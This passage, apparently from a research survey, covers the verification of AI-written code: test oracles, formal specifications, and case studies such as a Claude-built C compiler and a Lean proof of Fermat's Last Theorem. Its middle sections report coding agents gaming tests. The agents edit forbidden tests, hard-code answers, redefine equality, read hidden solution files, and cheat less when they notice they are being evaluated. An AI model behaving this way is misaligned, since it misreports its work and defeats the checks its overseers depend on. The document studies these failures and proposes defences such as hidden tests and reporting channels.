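| Random tests of a postcondition | An input that breaks the postcondition | The program met the postcondition on the inputs tried |
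| Prover | A step it could not prove, sometimes with a counterexample | The program meets the formal specification on every input |

The agent needs this feedback in a usable form. One missing bracket can cause dozens of compiler errors, so Li recommends showing the model the first few. A failed test shows that a result is wrong but not why. A debugger can help by recording how the program's values changed as it ran. A loop may make that record enormous, so a tool has to condense it.

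Random tests come closest to counterexample-guided synthesis without requiring a proof. Li's example is a C function that returns the absolute value of a number. A test program calls it on 1,000 random whole numbers and checks that each result is at least zero and equals either the input or its negative. This catches most mistakes but would almost certainly miss one in Li's own function. The lowest number that C normally stores in 32 bits is −2,147,483,648. Its positive counterpart doesn't fit, and on most computers negating the number returns it unchanged. A thousand random draws have about one chance in four million of including this number, whereas a solver that models 32-bit arithmetic can find it directly.

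A language model usually makes much better first guesses than a search through short programs, but it may ignore earlier counterexamples. An agent can fix one failing case and break another, so developers rerun the old tests after every change. Even then, the model may never propose a correct program.

A strong checker can make an unreliable code generator useful. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes Astrogator, a system that checks programs written in Ansible, a language administrators use to set up computers. The user confirms a short formal query worded much like English, and a model can then generate programs until one satisfies it. Some of the errors the paper reports in generated code were easy to overlook. One program meant to replace the setting `key` searched for any line starting with those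 letters, so it could also overwrite a setting called `keys`.

On 21 tasks, Astrogator confirmed 83 per cent of the correct programs and identified 92 per cent of the incorrect ones. Failing to confirm a correct program matters less than accepting an incorrect one, because the system can prompt the model for another program.

### A C compiler with GCC as the oracle

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much larger experiment at Anthropic in February 2026. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch, without internet access. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. It passed 99 per cent of the tests in most of the standard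 test suites.

C compilers suit this kind of work because other people have already written thousands of tests for them. At first each agent took a different failing test and fixed the cause. That stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, which is effectively one enormous test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel ran, Claude's compiler had handled its share of the files correctly. If it failed, the test program moved some of that share to GCC and tried again, until it had narrowed down the location of the fault. This let different agents work on bugs in different files. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled both files in a particular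 pair, and finding these pairs took a further search.

Several defects remained:

- The compiler could not produce small enough code for the first stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. Its output exceeded 60 kilobytes, the limit was 32, and it called GCC for that stage instead.
- The agents' assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a runnable program, were still unreliable.
- Programs ran more slowly than those from GCC, even with GCC's optimizations switched off.
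- Some projects did not compile, and towards the end new features often broke old ones.

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Lattner took the project as evidence that AI automates implementation and makes design more important.

The agents worked without supervision, but Carlini worked mostly on the tests and the environment around them, because an agent with a faulty checker "will solve the wrong problem". Carlini watched for new kinds of mistake and wrote tests to catch them, which is the checker's job in counterexample-guided synthesis.

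### A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, written for other mathematicians. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, this took 11 days and about six billion output tokens. The Lean version was 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean proofs.

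The agents divided the theorem into smaller ones, about 29,500 of which appear in the finished proof. Lean could accept or reject each piece as soon as an agent wrote it, but early attempts still failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records how the statements depend on each other and which ones still need proofs. Tianyi Peng, the researcher running the project, occasionally told them what to work on next.

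In a second run, 1,000 agents proved the theorem in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that they used a third as many tokens as the first run and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. But they had a considerable head start, because Anthropic gave them 59 intermediate statements to aim for, the necessary definitions and 47 results proved in the first run. The experiment shows that agents can organize the work themselves once they know the main stages of the proof.

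Few software projects have a specification as good as this theorem's. It fits on one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. It makes no assumptions about the physical world, so a worn part, like a turnstile's damper, can't make it wrong. It also covers infinitely many numbers, so agents can't succeed by handling a few cases separately. Any valid proof will do, however long or ugly, whereas compiler users also care how fast their programs run.

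People still had to check that the agents had proved the right statement, because Lean would also accept a proof of a subtly different theorem, such as one with the wrong definition of a power. Anthropic used a program to confirm that the agents' statement matched the one already in Mathlib.

Anthropic also checked the proof's assumptions and found that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, the basic statements that Lean accepts without proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that the agents left no instances of `sorry`, the word that stands in for a missing proof in a Lean file.

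Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why these checks matter. The security company found a Lean function for cutting up text whose logical definition and compiled version disagreed. For a piece at an impossibly distant position, the logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled version returned the whole text. The company combined the two results to "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one. From that contradiction, it "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, which Lean marked as correct.

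The fault was outside Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs. The trick used an option that trusts the compiler. Lean lists this trust as an additional axiom, so anyone who checked the bogus proof's axioms would have seen it. Lean's developers fixed the fault within five days.

Nobody has to read the 29,500 smaller theorems to trust the final one. A bad definition in the middle of the proof might leave the agents stuck, but it could not make Lean accept a false conclusion. Anyone reusing those theorems does need to check that the definitions mean what their names suggest. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate effort to formalize the theorem, told Anthropic that such proofs are now robust enough to build on. He also says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that the result reveals nothing new about mathematics, only about what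 formalization can now do.

### When the tests are the only oracle

Most projects have neither an established program to compare with nor a complete formal specification. They rely on a fixed set of tests, and a program can pass them without doing its job. Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers, *x* and *y*, and the only tests are that 3 and 5 give 5, and 7 and 2 give 7. A program that returns 5 if *x* is 3 and otherwise returns 7 passes both. The checker in counterexample-guided synthesis would find another pair on which this program fails, but with only these two tests, the loop stops.

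This is test gaming, which researchers often call reward hacking because developers use passing tests as a reward when they train coding models. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes several varieties. An agent may recognize particular test inputs and return the expected answers, change the tests themselves, or, less obviously, fit the program's logic to the visible tests. In one repair to Carbon, a date-handling library, an agent added a branch specifically to suit the settings used in a test. Such a branch may work in general, but passing the test is no evidence that it does.

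*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a program that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones may simply contain an honest mistake. Its monitor therefore reports gaming only when the code copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers designed to pass them.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured gaming without judging the code. For *ImpossibleBench*, they took existing programming tasks and made the tests contradict the written specification. In some tasks they changed one expected result, and in others they added a second test that required a different result for the same input. They told the agents that the specification took priority, so any program that passed the tests must have violated the specification.

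GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks based on real software repairs when one expected result was wrong, and 54 per cent when two tests conflicted. On short, self-contained functions with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9 per cent. Claude models mostly edited the tests, even though their instructions forbade it. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. Some programs counted how often a test had called them so that they could return two different outputs for the same input, and others redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

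### How often newer models game tests

Measurements from 2026 vary so much that no single rate of gaming describes current models. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and two Chinese models on ImpossibleBench and found that the models gamed between 78 and 100 per cent of the tasks. On another benchmark, EvilGenie, the same models gamed the tasks at most 2 per cent of the time. In November, Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, tested the next Claude generation on ImpossibleBench's short functions. The gaming rate was 21.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 per cent for Haiku 5.5.

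The experiments on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 used different setups, so the difference in their results does not necessarily mean that Anthropic solved the problem in three months. Zhong and colleagues had already shown that the setup can have a large effect. On short functions with conflicting tests, GPT-5 gamed the tests 92 per cent of the time under loose instructions, but 1 per cent of the time when told to stop and explain any flawed test.

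Agents may also look for the answer instead of working it out. For each of 89 tasks, Roth and colleagues put the solution and the hidden tests in a folder on the agent's computer. GPT-5.6 opened those files in 34 per cent of tasks without a warning, 16 per cent after a general warning about unintended shortcuts, and none after an instruction not to open files with solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 48 per cent of tasks without a warning and 60 per cent after the general warning. It still opened them in 16 per cent when the instructions named the folder and forbade reading it.

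Agents search for the answer even when it has been removed. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models new problems in an environment where no answer could leak. On the hardest problems, nearly every model still looked for one in the project's history or searched the computer for a newer copy of the code. Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments where the answers were available, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the traces alone.

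The newest models appear to game tests less often. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that reached this conclusion about OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time on a benchmark that offers tempting shortcuts, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5.

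However, Fable 5.2 may behave better when there are signs that someone is testing it. In one task, its cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent when peralice added a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1. peralice calls these results tentative, and they come from a deliberately obvious trap, but they are a reason to expect more cheating in ordinary work than in benchmarks.

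### Making tests harder to game

Hiding the tests is the most direct remedy. When Zhong and colleagues did this, gaming almost disappeared, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks because they had less information. Making the tests read-only restored the agents' honest performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but not from adding special cases or redefining comparisons.

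A developer can combine the two by giving the agent some tests to work with and keeping others to decide whether to accept the code. The second group must stay hidden from the agent, because if it receives their failures as feedback, it can fit its code to those tests too. If someone can write a postcondition, checking it on new random inputs each time makes code that special-cases particular inputs much less useful.

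More attempts give a model more opportunities to game the tests. Zhong and colleagues found that, averaged over the models they tested, allowing several submissions with feedback raised honest success on software repairs from 80 to 83 per cent and gaming on tasks with conflicting tests from 33 to 38 per cent.

Agents also game tests less when they have an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for a person. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave agents a tool for reporting faulty tests, along with a written policy against gaming. The table shows the effect of these measures and of simpler instructions.

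| Measure | Experiment | Gaming without it | Gaming with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | Zhong and colleagues: GPT-5, short functions with conflicting tests | 92% | 1% |
| Option to stop and call a person | Zhong and colleagues: GPT-5, software repairs with conflicting tests | 54% | 9% |
| One sentence against special cases | Ghosh: Claude Sonnet 5.5, 60 short functions with one wrong test | 37% | 2% |
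| Policy and reporting tool | Gomez: eight models, nine problems with faulty tests | 23.6% | 5.3% |

These measures work better for some models than for others. The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than GPT-5. In Gomez's experiment, a brief instruction alone reduced gaming only to 16.9 per cent, the reporting tool alone to 15 and the policy alone to 9.7. Gomez excluded models that rarely gamed tests to begin with, so 23.6 per cent overstates the rate for a typical model.

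With both the policy and the tool, six of the eight models stopped gaming, while the other two, both Gemini models, continued. The models solved about as many problems as before. In 15 of the 19 remaining cases, the agent had altered the test files, which a developer can prevent by running the final check on a copy of the tests that the agent cannot edit.

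## Checking the specification and deciding which side is wrong

An agent that corrects code until it meets a specification will carry over any mistakes in the specification. Even a proof that the code meets the specification doesn't prevent this, because the specification may permit wrong results.

Lahiri gives an example that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The function was supposed to return the elements that two lists, *a* and *b*, have in common. GPT-4's specification set two conditions on the result *r*:

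- *x* ∈ *r* ⇒ (*x* ∈ *a* and *x* ∈ *b*), for every *x*
- no element occurs twice in *r*

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would pass verification whatever *a* and *b* contained, because an empty list has no elements that could break either condition. The mistake is the implication, ⇒, which only requires every element of the result to be in both lists. An equivalence, ⇔, would also require the result to include every element that the lists share.

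### Testing a specification with wrong answers

GPT-4's specification was sound because it accepted all correct results, but it was not complete because it also accepted some incorrect ones. Lahiri describes a way to estimate both properties from tests, each consisting of an input and its correct output. The specification is sound on the tests if it accepts all of them. To measure completeness, the developer alters the output of each test and calculates the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects. The developer can do both checks before any code exists.

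For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3. The table shows how the two versions of the specification treat that result and five altered ones.

| Output | Original (⇒) | Corrected (⇔) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2, 3, 4 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 2 | Accepts | Accepts |

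The original specification rejects two of the five altered outputs, and the corrected one rejects four. Both accept 3, 2, which is correct if the order doesn't matter. Completeness is therefore measured as the share of altered outputs rejected, and a score below 100 per cent doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong. If the user does care about the order, both specifications lack a condition.

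Automated checks of this kind found three specifications that reviewers had mislabelled and two inconsistent ones that contained copying errors. With only a few tests, the checks may miss a specification that wrongly rejects valid results, because no test covers those results. Lahiri adds that the altered outputs should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. A developer can also alter the program instead of its output, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet's server.

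### Specifications that pass because they say little

A specification's guarantee, or postcondition, also depends on its precondition, which an input must meet for the guarantee to apply. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) shows how both can be wrong at once. Its example is a Java function that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a precondition that limited the input to the characters from A to z in the computer's ordering. This excluded + and ~, which the function handles correctly. The model's postcondition required only that a lower-case letter produce some capital letter. The function passed verification, but so would one that turned b into Q.

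The postcondition needs to be stricter and the precondition looser, so a single score would not tell an agent what to change. Spec-Harness therefore reports four:

- the share of correct outputs that the postcondition accepts
- the share of altered outputs that it rejects
- the share of valid inputs that the precondition accepts
- the share of invalid inputs that it rejects

For each test, Spec-Harness replaces the body of the function with a fixed input and output. It then uses a prover to try to show that the specification accepts the case and, separately, that the specification rejects it. A case counts only if one of these proofs succeeds, so the score does not fall when the prover proves neither.

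Misu and colleagues applied this to 14,936 specifications that had already passed verification. Two older tools and six language models had written them. Of these, 22.7 per cent had no postcondition, and 1,888 were just the original program with nothing added. In 5.6 per cent the model had changed the program, much as some agents edit tests. Only 35.6 per cent of the specifications accepted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the altered ones.

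Houdini, a tool that predates language models, had the highest pass rate, 94 per cent on one of the two benchmarks. It generates conditions from templates and deletes any that the verifier disproves. But the verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. In 91 per cent of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, so the program passed with nothing left to prove.

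Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a specification with the same defect in *Beyond Type-checking*. The postcondition accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected every wrong one, so it would have seemed perfect if measured alone. But the precondition accepted none of the inputs that the function had to handle.

Misu and colleagues also let coding agents see the four scores while they worked. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which an agent's specification passed verification and reached at least 75 per cent on both postcondition scores. The researchers calculated these results from tests the agents had not seen.

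| Agent | SpecGenBench, verifier only | SpecGenBench, with scores | FormalBench, verifier only | FormalBench, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 52 | 62 | 23 | 28 |
| Codex (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 60 | 75 | 25 | 41 |
| VeriAct (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 57 | 63 | 25 | 28 |

The gains are statistically significant for Codex on both benchmarks and for Claude Code on SpecGenBench. VeriAct, an agent the researchers built to use the scores, gained less than Codex did with the same model, so an ordinary coding agent can use this feedback without modification. But stronger specifications are harder to prove. When Claude Code received the scores, the share of its FormalBench specifications that passed verification fell from 68 to 45 per cent.

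Spec-Harness gets its correct outputs by running a reference program that the researchers already trusted. If a developer uses a program that may be faulty instead, the scores measure only how well the specification describes what that program does, including its faults.

### Writing a specification from a request

An agent that starts from a user's request has no trusted program to run. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in this position on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. For each problem, the agents wrote a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. They could run Verus and revise their work, but the three sample tests they received showed only behaviour that the specification should accept.

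Codeforces is a good source of realistic mistakes because contestants can attack each other's programs with inputs chosen to break them. A successful attack produces a wrong output caused by a real mistake, which is what Lahiri wanted altered outputs to resemble. Inputs that the website rejects as invalid test the precondition.

A specification can be wrong even for a simple task, such as finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the number 20 first appears at position 1, counting from 0. A postcondition that requires only a 20 at the returned position would also accept position 3. A precondition that requires each number to be larger than the one before would exclude this list.

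Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test for 78 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex's for 58 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6's for 51 per cent. The figures for three models with downloadable weights were between 22 and 26 per cent. For a further 19 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that accepted everything it should have but also an invalid input or a wrong output.

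When GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a faulty specification in Agarwal and colleagues' study, it usually still understood the problem well enough to program it. Of the 187 such problems in which each input had a single correct output, it solved 153 in Python. It was worse at reviewing its own specifications, and approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong. Newer models may do better, but contest problems are much more precise than most users' requests.

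Researchers use "sound" and "complete" in opposite senses, which makes these results awkward to compare with others. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification "sound" if it rejects incorrect behaviour and "complete" if it accepts correct behaviour, while Lahiri uses the terms the other way round. KAIST's Expecto project follows the same usage as Agarwal and colleagues, and counts a specification as sound if it rejects more than half of the wrong outputs tried.

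Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, describe a system called VeriSpecGen that links each part of a specification to the part of the request it came from. Given the request "find the most frequent element", it works as follows:

1. A language model splits the request into separate requirements. Here, the list must not be empty, no element may occur more often than the result, and there is a rule for ties.
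2. For each requirement, the model writes tests with correct outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs. VeriSpecGen records which requirement each test belongs to.
3. The model writes a specification in Lean, with separate clauses for the requirements where possible.
4. Lean tries to prove that the specification gives the right verdict on each test. If Lean can't decide, a language model judges that test.
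5. When a test fails, the model sees the requirement behind it and repairs that clause. For the list 1, 2, for instance, the tie rule makes 1 the answer. The first specification also accepted 2, so only the clause about ties needed to change.
6. Once all the tests pass, the model writes new ones intended to break the specification, and returns to step 5 if any succeed.

On VERINA, a set of 189 problems, this raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 59.0 to 86.6 per cent. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the 59.0 per cent is for a single attempt, while VeriSpecGen could revise 25 times. But simpler methods with the same number of revisions still did worse. Opus reached 72.2 per cent when it judged its own specifications without tests, and 73.8 per cent with tests but without splitting the request into requirements. Without step 6, the rate was 81.0 per cent.

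With a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, the two simpler methods lowered the success rate from 29.3 per cent for a single attempt to 27.0 per cent with self-judgement and 20.9 per cent with tests alone. The full method raised it to 50.3 per cent. A weaker model apparently needs feedback that identifies the failed requirement, and may make a specification worse if the feedback shows only that something failed.

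VeriSpecGen also needs correct outputs for its tests. In these experiments, they came from a program written by a language model. If that program misinterprets the request, the tests will favour a specification with the same misinterpretation. Such a specification would fail VERINA's own tests, which VeriSpecGen did not have access to, so the 86.6 per cent figure already accounts for these errors. A user without independent tests would not notice them.

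### When code and specification disagree

If a program fails verification, changing either the program or the specification can remove the conflict, and logic alone does not determine which to change. *Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models* (Mirchev, Costea and colleagues, 2024) presents ProofRover, a tool that can repair both. It starts from a program and a specification, both written by a language model from the same request.

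In their example, the request was for a function that finds the first odd number in a list. The program returned the number's position, or −1 if the list had no odd numbers. The specification required the number at the returned position to be odd and every number before it to be even. The specification's author had not considered lists without odd numbers, so no program could satisfy the specification for the list 2, 2, 4.

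ProofRover first looks for what the specification and the code both imply, which here is that any numbers before the returned position are even. A repair has to preserve this and ensure that the specification never refers to a position outside the list. The two sides differ on whether the returned position always holds an odd number. ProofRover picks the disputed statement that conflicts with the most statements the repair has to preserve. Here that is the one in the specification, so ProofRover asks a language model to correct it. The corrected version requires an odd number only if the returned position is inside the list.

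The program then meets that condition, but so would a program that returned −1 for every list. Deleting all the specification's conditions would also have ended the conflict. ProofRover uses tests to rule out such repairs, and the developer can mark a test as trusted. Each of the following tests leads to a different outcome.

| Trusted test | What has to change |
|---|---|
| For 2, 3, 4, the result is 0 or more | The specification must no longer permit −1 for this list |
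| For 2, 2, 4, the result is −1 | The specification gains a condition for lists without odd numbers |
| For 2, 2, 4, the result is −3, the length of the list with a minus sign | The specification gains a different condition, and the program has to change too |

A verifier would accept either −1 or −3, so the choice between them comes from whoever wrote the test. Unless someone has marked the test as trusted, ProofRover treats it as one more piece of evidence. The program and the second test both give −1 for 2, 2, 4, so the specification is outnumbered and ProofRover changes it.

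In trials on 60 programs that conflicted with their specifications, ProofRover resolved 37 per cent of the conflicts on average. A plain repair request resolved 21 per cent, and one with detailed instructions resolved 29 per cent. The trials used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current agents would probably do better with any of these methods.

Of 374 programs that had passed verification against their own AI-written specifications, 253 had a test that the program or the specification failed. ProofRover made the program, specification and test agree in only 30 per cent of these cases, hardly more often than the simpler methods. Where it succeeded, however, the specifications rejected an average of 88 per cent of altered outputs, up from 27 per cent.

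### What agreement among three artifacts shows

ProofRover lets two artifacts outvote a third. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, had already described a stricter checker, which accepts a program only if its code, its formal annotations and a prose description all agree. The annotations are the precondition, the postcondition and any loop invariants. Clover makes six checks:

1. Dafny checks that the code meets the annotations.
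2. GPT-4 writes new code from the annotations alone, and Clover compares its outputs with those of the original code.
3. GPT-4 writes new code from the description, and Clover makes the same comparison.
4. GPT-4 writes new annotations from the description, and Dafny tries to prove them equivalent to the originals.
5. GPT-4 writes a new description from the annotations, and then judges in a separate request whether it means the same as the original.
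6. GPT-4 does the same with a description written from the code.

The second check is meant to catch annotations that permit too much, since code written from them may behave differently from the original. On a set of textbook-level programs, Clover accepted 87 per cent of the correct ones and none of the deliberately incorrect ones. It also found six incorrect programs in a collection of human-written programs.

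Sun and colleagues assume that the description is precise enough to determine one result for every input. Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose that a model writes the code, the annotations and the description, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. As a worst case, suppose also that when all three are wrong, they make the same mistake and therefore agree. The chance that all three are right is 0.9³ = 0.729, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³ = 0.001. If they agree, the chance that they are wrong is

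0.001 / (0.729 + 0.001) ≈ 0.0014,

or about 1 in 730. Agreement is then strong evidence.

Now suppose that the model never makes a mistake in writing but has a 10 per cent chance of misreading the prompt before it starts. All three artifacts follow the same reading, so they always agree, whether or not the reading is right. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a misreading once they have agreed is

P(misread | agree) = P(agree | misread) × P(misread) / P(agree) = 1 × 0.1 / 1 = 0.1.

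The check leaves the chance of a misreading at 10 per cent. If both misreadings and writing mistakes are possible, the check lowers the program's chance of being wrong from 19 per cent to about 10.1 per cent, because it removes nearly all the writing mistakes but none of the misreadings.

Suppose a user asks a model to "remove duplicates" and wants every repeated number gone. If the model thinks the user wants to keep one copy of each, the description, the postcondition and the program will all follow that interpretation. They can then pass all six checks, and the user receives a wrong program with a valid proof. Generating a fourth artifact from the same prompt would not help, but an example that the user has confirmed would, because it does not depend on how the model read the prompt.

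Real errors fall between these two cases. Sun and colleagues keep some requests to GPT-4 separate so that one answer does not influence the next, but they acknowledge that the answers still share the model's biases. Using different models might make the errors more independent, although every model would still start from the same ambiguous words.

### Specifications written beside faulty code

A model can also copy a misreading of the problem from the program it is supposed to check. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected 1,403 short C programs, 500 correct and 903 incorrect, that people had written for 500 contest problems. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each received a problem and a program, with no indication of whether the program was correct, and wrote a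 formal specification. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

An incorrect program should fail, but it can fail for the wrong reason. Suppose a zoo admits children under 5 free, and a faulty program charges everyone aged 4 or over. The table illustrates the researchers' categories with this invented example and gives the number of specifications in each for the 903 incorrect programs.

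| Category | Example for the zoo | Faulty program | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Free for under-5s only | Fails | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Wrong | Free for under-6s only | Fails | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Misled by the code | Free for under-4s only | Passes | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Weak | The price is never negative | Passes | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Unclassified | | Fails | 303 | 82 | 116 |
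| Invalid syntax | | Fails | 176 | 413 | 390 |

Each model wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the incorrect programs. The researchers sorted most specifications automatically by running the programs on up to 40 tests and seeing which results each specification accepted. This probably undercounts GPT-5.5's successes because many of its specifications were too elaborate to classify. In a sample of 50, human reviewers judged 15 to be faithful, while the automatic method found only 7.

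GPT-5.5 wrote 33 specifications that let a faulty program pass, and 27 of them followed the faulty code. These misled specifications are harder to detect than weak ones. A weak specification accepts some altered outputs, but a misled one may reject them all, so it can get a perfect score if the tests take their correct outputs from the faulty program. Only tests based on the requirement will detect it. Misled specifications also occurred with simple programs, and 38 of GPT-5.4-mini's 48 were for programs without loops.

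A successful proof was therefore only moderate evidence that a program was correct. With GPT-5.5's specifications, 126 of the 500 correct programs and 33 of the 903 incorrect ones passed, so about one in five of the programs that passed was wrong. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs, the share would have been about one in eight. A failed proof was even weaker evidence that a program was incorrect, because 75 per cent of the correct programs failed, compared with 96 per cent of the incorrect ones.

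Asking a model to reason about the code in prose was a better way to recognize correct programs. In a subset of 557 programs, GPT-5.5 using a method called HoarePrompt approved 87.5 per cent of the correct ones and 6.4 per cent of the incorrect ones. It approved a slightly larger share of incorrect programs than the formal method did, but more than three times as many correct ones. Unlike a proof, its approval gives no guarantee for inputs that the model overlooked.

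Seeing the requirement could make a correct program harder to verify. Of the 500 correct programs, 183 were verified against the specifications GPT-5.5 wrote from the code alone, compared with 126 when it also saw the requirement. One problem asked for the number of cells in a diamond that starts as one cell and grows by a layer at each step. The program used the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and Frama-C proved it immediately. When it also saw the requirement, it described how the diamond grows, and the automatic provers could not show that the formula followed from that description. The copied formula was a worse specification because the program would have passed just as easily if the formula had been wrong.

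Wang and colleagues then tried a more careful procedure. The model first worked out the expected conditions from the requirement alone, then wrote a specification with the code in view. It revised the specification up to three times, using the verifier's messages and a language model's judgement on whether to continue. On correct programs, all three models improved, and GPT-5.5's passes rose from 126 to 166. On incorrect programs, the results were less stable. The number of faithful specifications rose from 222 to 291 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 219 to 257 for DeepSeek. For GPT-5.5, it rose from 235 to 256 before any revision, peaked after the first round and then fell to 251.

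The likely reason is that a failed proof means the specification or its supporting conditions need work if the program is correct, but may point to a bug the specification was meant to reveal if the program is faulty. In the second case, revising the specification until the proof succeeds hides the bug. It is therefore a warning sign when a specification is revised to match the code more closely after each failed proof.

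Wang and colleagues ran all three models with reasoning switched off. Agents that reason and check their work would probably write more faithful specifications, and the best agents in Verus-SpecGym did much better on similar contest problems. Those agents worked in another language, faced different tests and were not shown a program that could mislead them, so the results are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues' study leaves open how much reasoning alone would reduce the influence of faulty code.

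One precaution would be to have the model write the postcondition before it sees the program, and then forbid changes to it. The model would still need the code afterwards to write loop invariants, which depend on how the program works. When GPT-5.5 had only the requirement and the function's name and inputs, its specifications passed 10 per cent of the correct programs. The two-stage procedure was less strict, because it let the model rewrite its conditions once it had the code. Locking the postcondition would stop the model from changing it to fit a faulty program after a failed proof, but any mistake in it would remain until somebody compared it with what the user wanted.

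## Discovering requirements that nobody stated

Comparing a specification with what the user wants helps only if the user knows what the program needs. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a user who doesn't. A shop's online checkout keeps timing out, so the owner asks a coding agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request is clear and sensible, but according to the shop's logs, most of the timed-out payments went through and only the response was lost. A module that simply retries the payment will charge those customers twice.

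The owner's domain assumption, that a payment without a response has failed, is false. Clarifying questions are little help here because they recover what a user knows but has not said. The owner could say how many times to retry, but would not think to mention double charges. An agent that reads the logs can find the missing requirement and have the program check whether an order is already paid before retrying. IronFleet's server needed similar protection against repeated requests, but its developers knew about the danger.

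### Two ways to learn what is missing

Liu and colleagues define each true requirement *r*ᵢ as a check on the delivered program *x* that gives 1 if the program meets the requirement and 0 if it does not. The outcome is the product of all the checks:

*U*(*x*) = *r*₁(*x*) × *r*₂(*x*) × … × *r*ₙ(*x*)

The outcome equals 1 only if the program meets every requirement. For the shop, *r*₁ could be that the program completes orders whose payment timed out, and *r*₂ that no customer pays twice for one order. The plain retry meets the first and fails the second, so its outcome is 1 × 0 = 0.

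The true requirements stay fixed throughout a task, while the stated requirements grow or change as the user learns more and sends new instructions. Liu and colleagues add a third set, the inferred requirements, which are the agent's current estimate of what the program must do. An agent that follows instructions literally keeps its inferred requirements identical to the stated ones, so its estimate includes only what the user has already worked out.

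The agent can learn of a missing requirement from the user or from the project. In the first case, the agent delivers the plain retry, customers complain, and the owner asks for a program that doesn't charge customers twice. This takes at least one faulty delivery, and in a live shop customers lose money as a result. In the second case, the agent reads the payment records before it delivers anything. Liu and colleagues call this ability "outcome alignment", meaning that the agent delivers a program with *U*(*x*) = 1 while the user's stated requirements are still incomplete.

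### Testing agents on what users do not know

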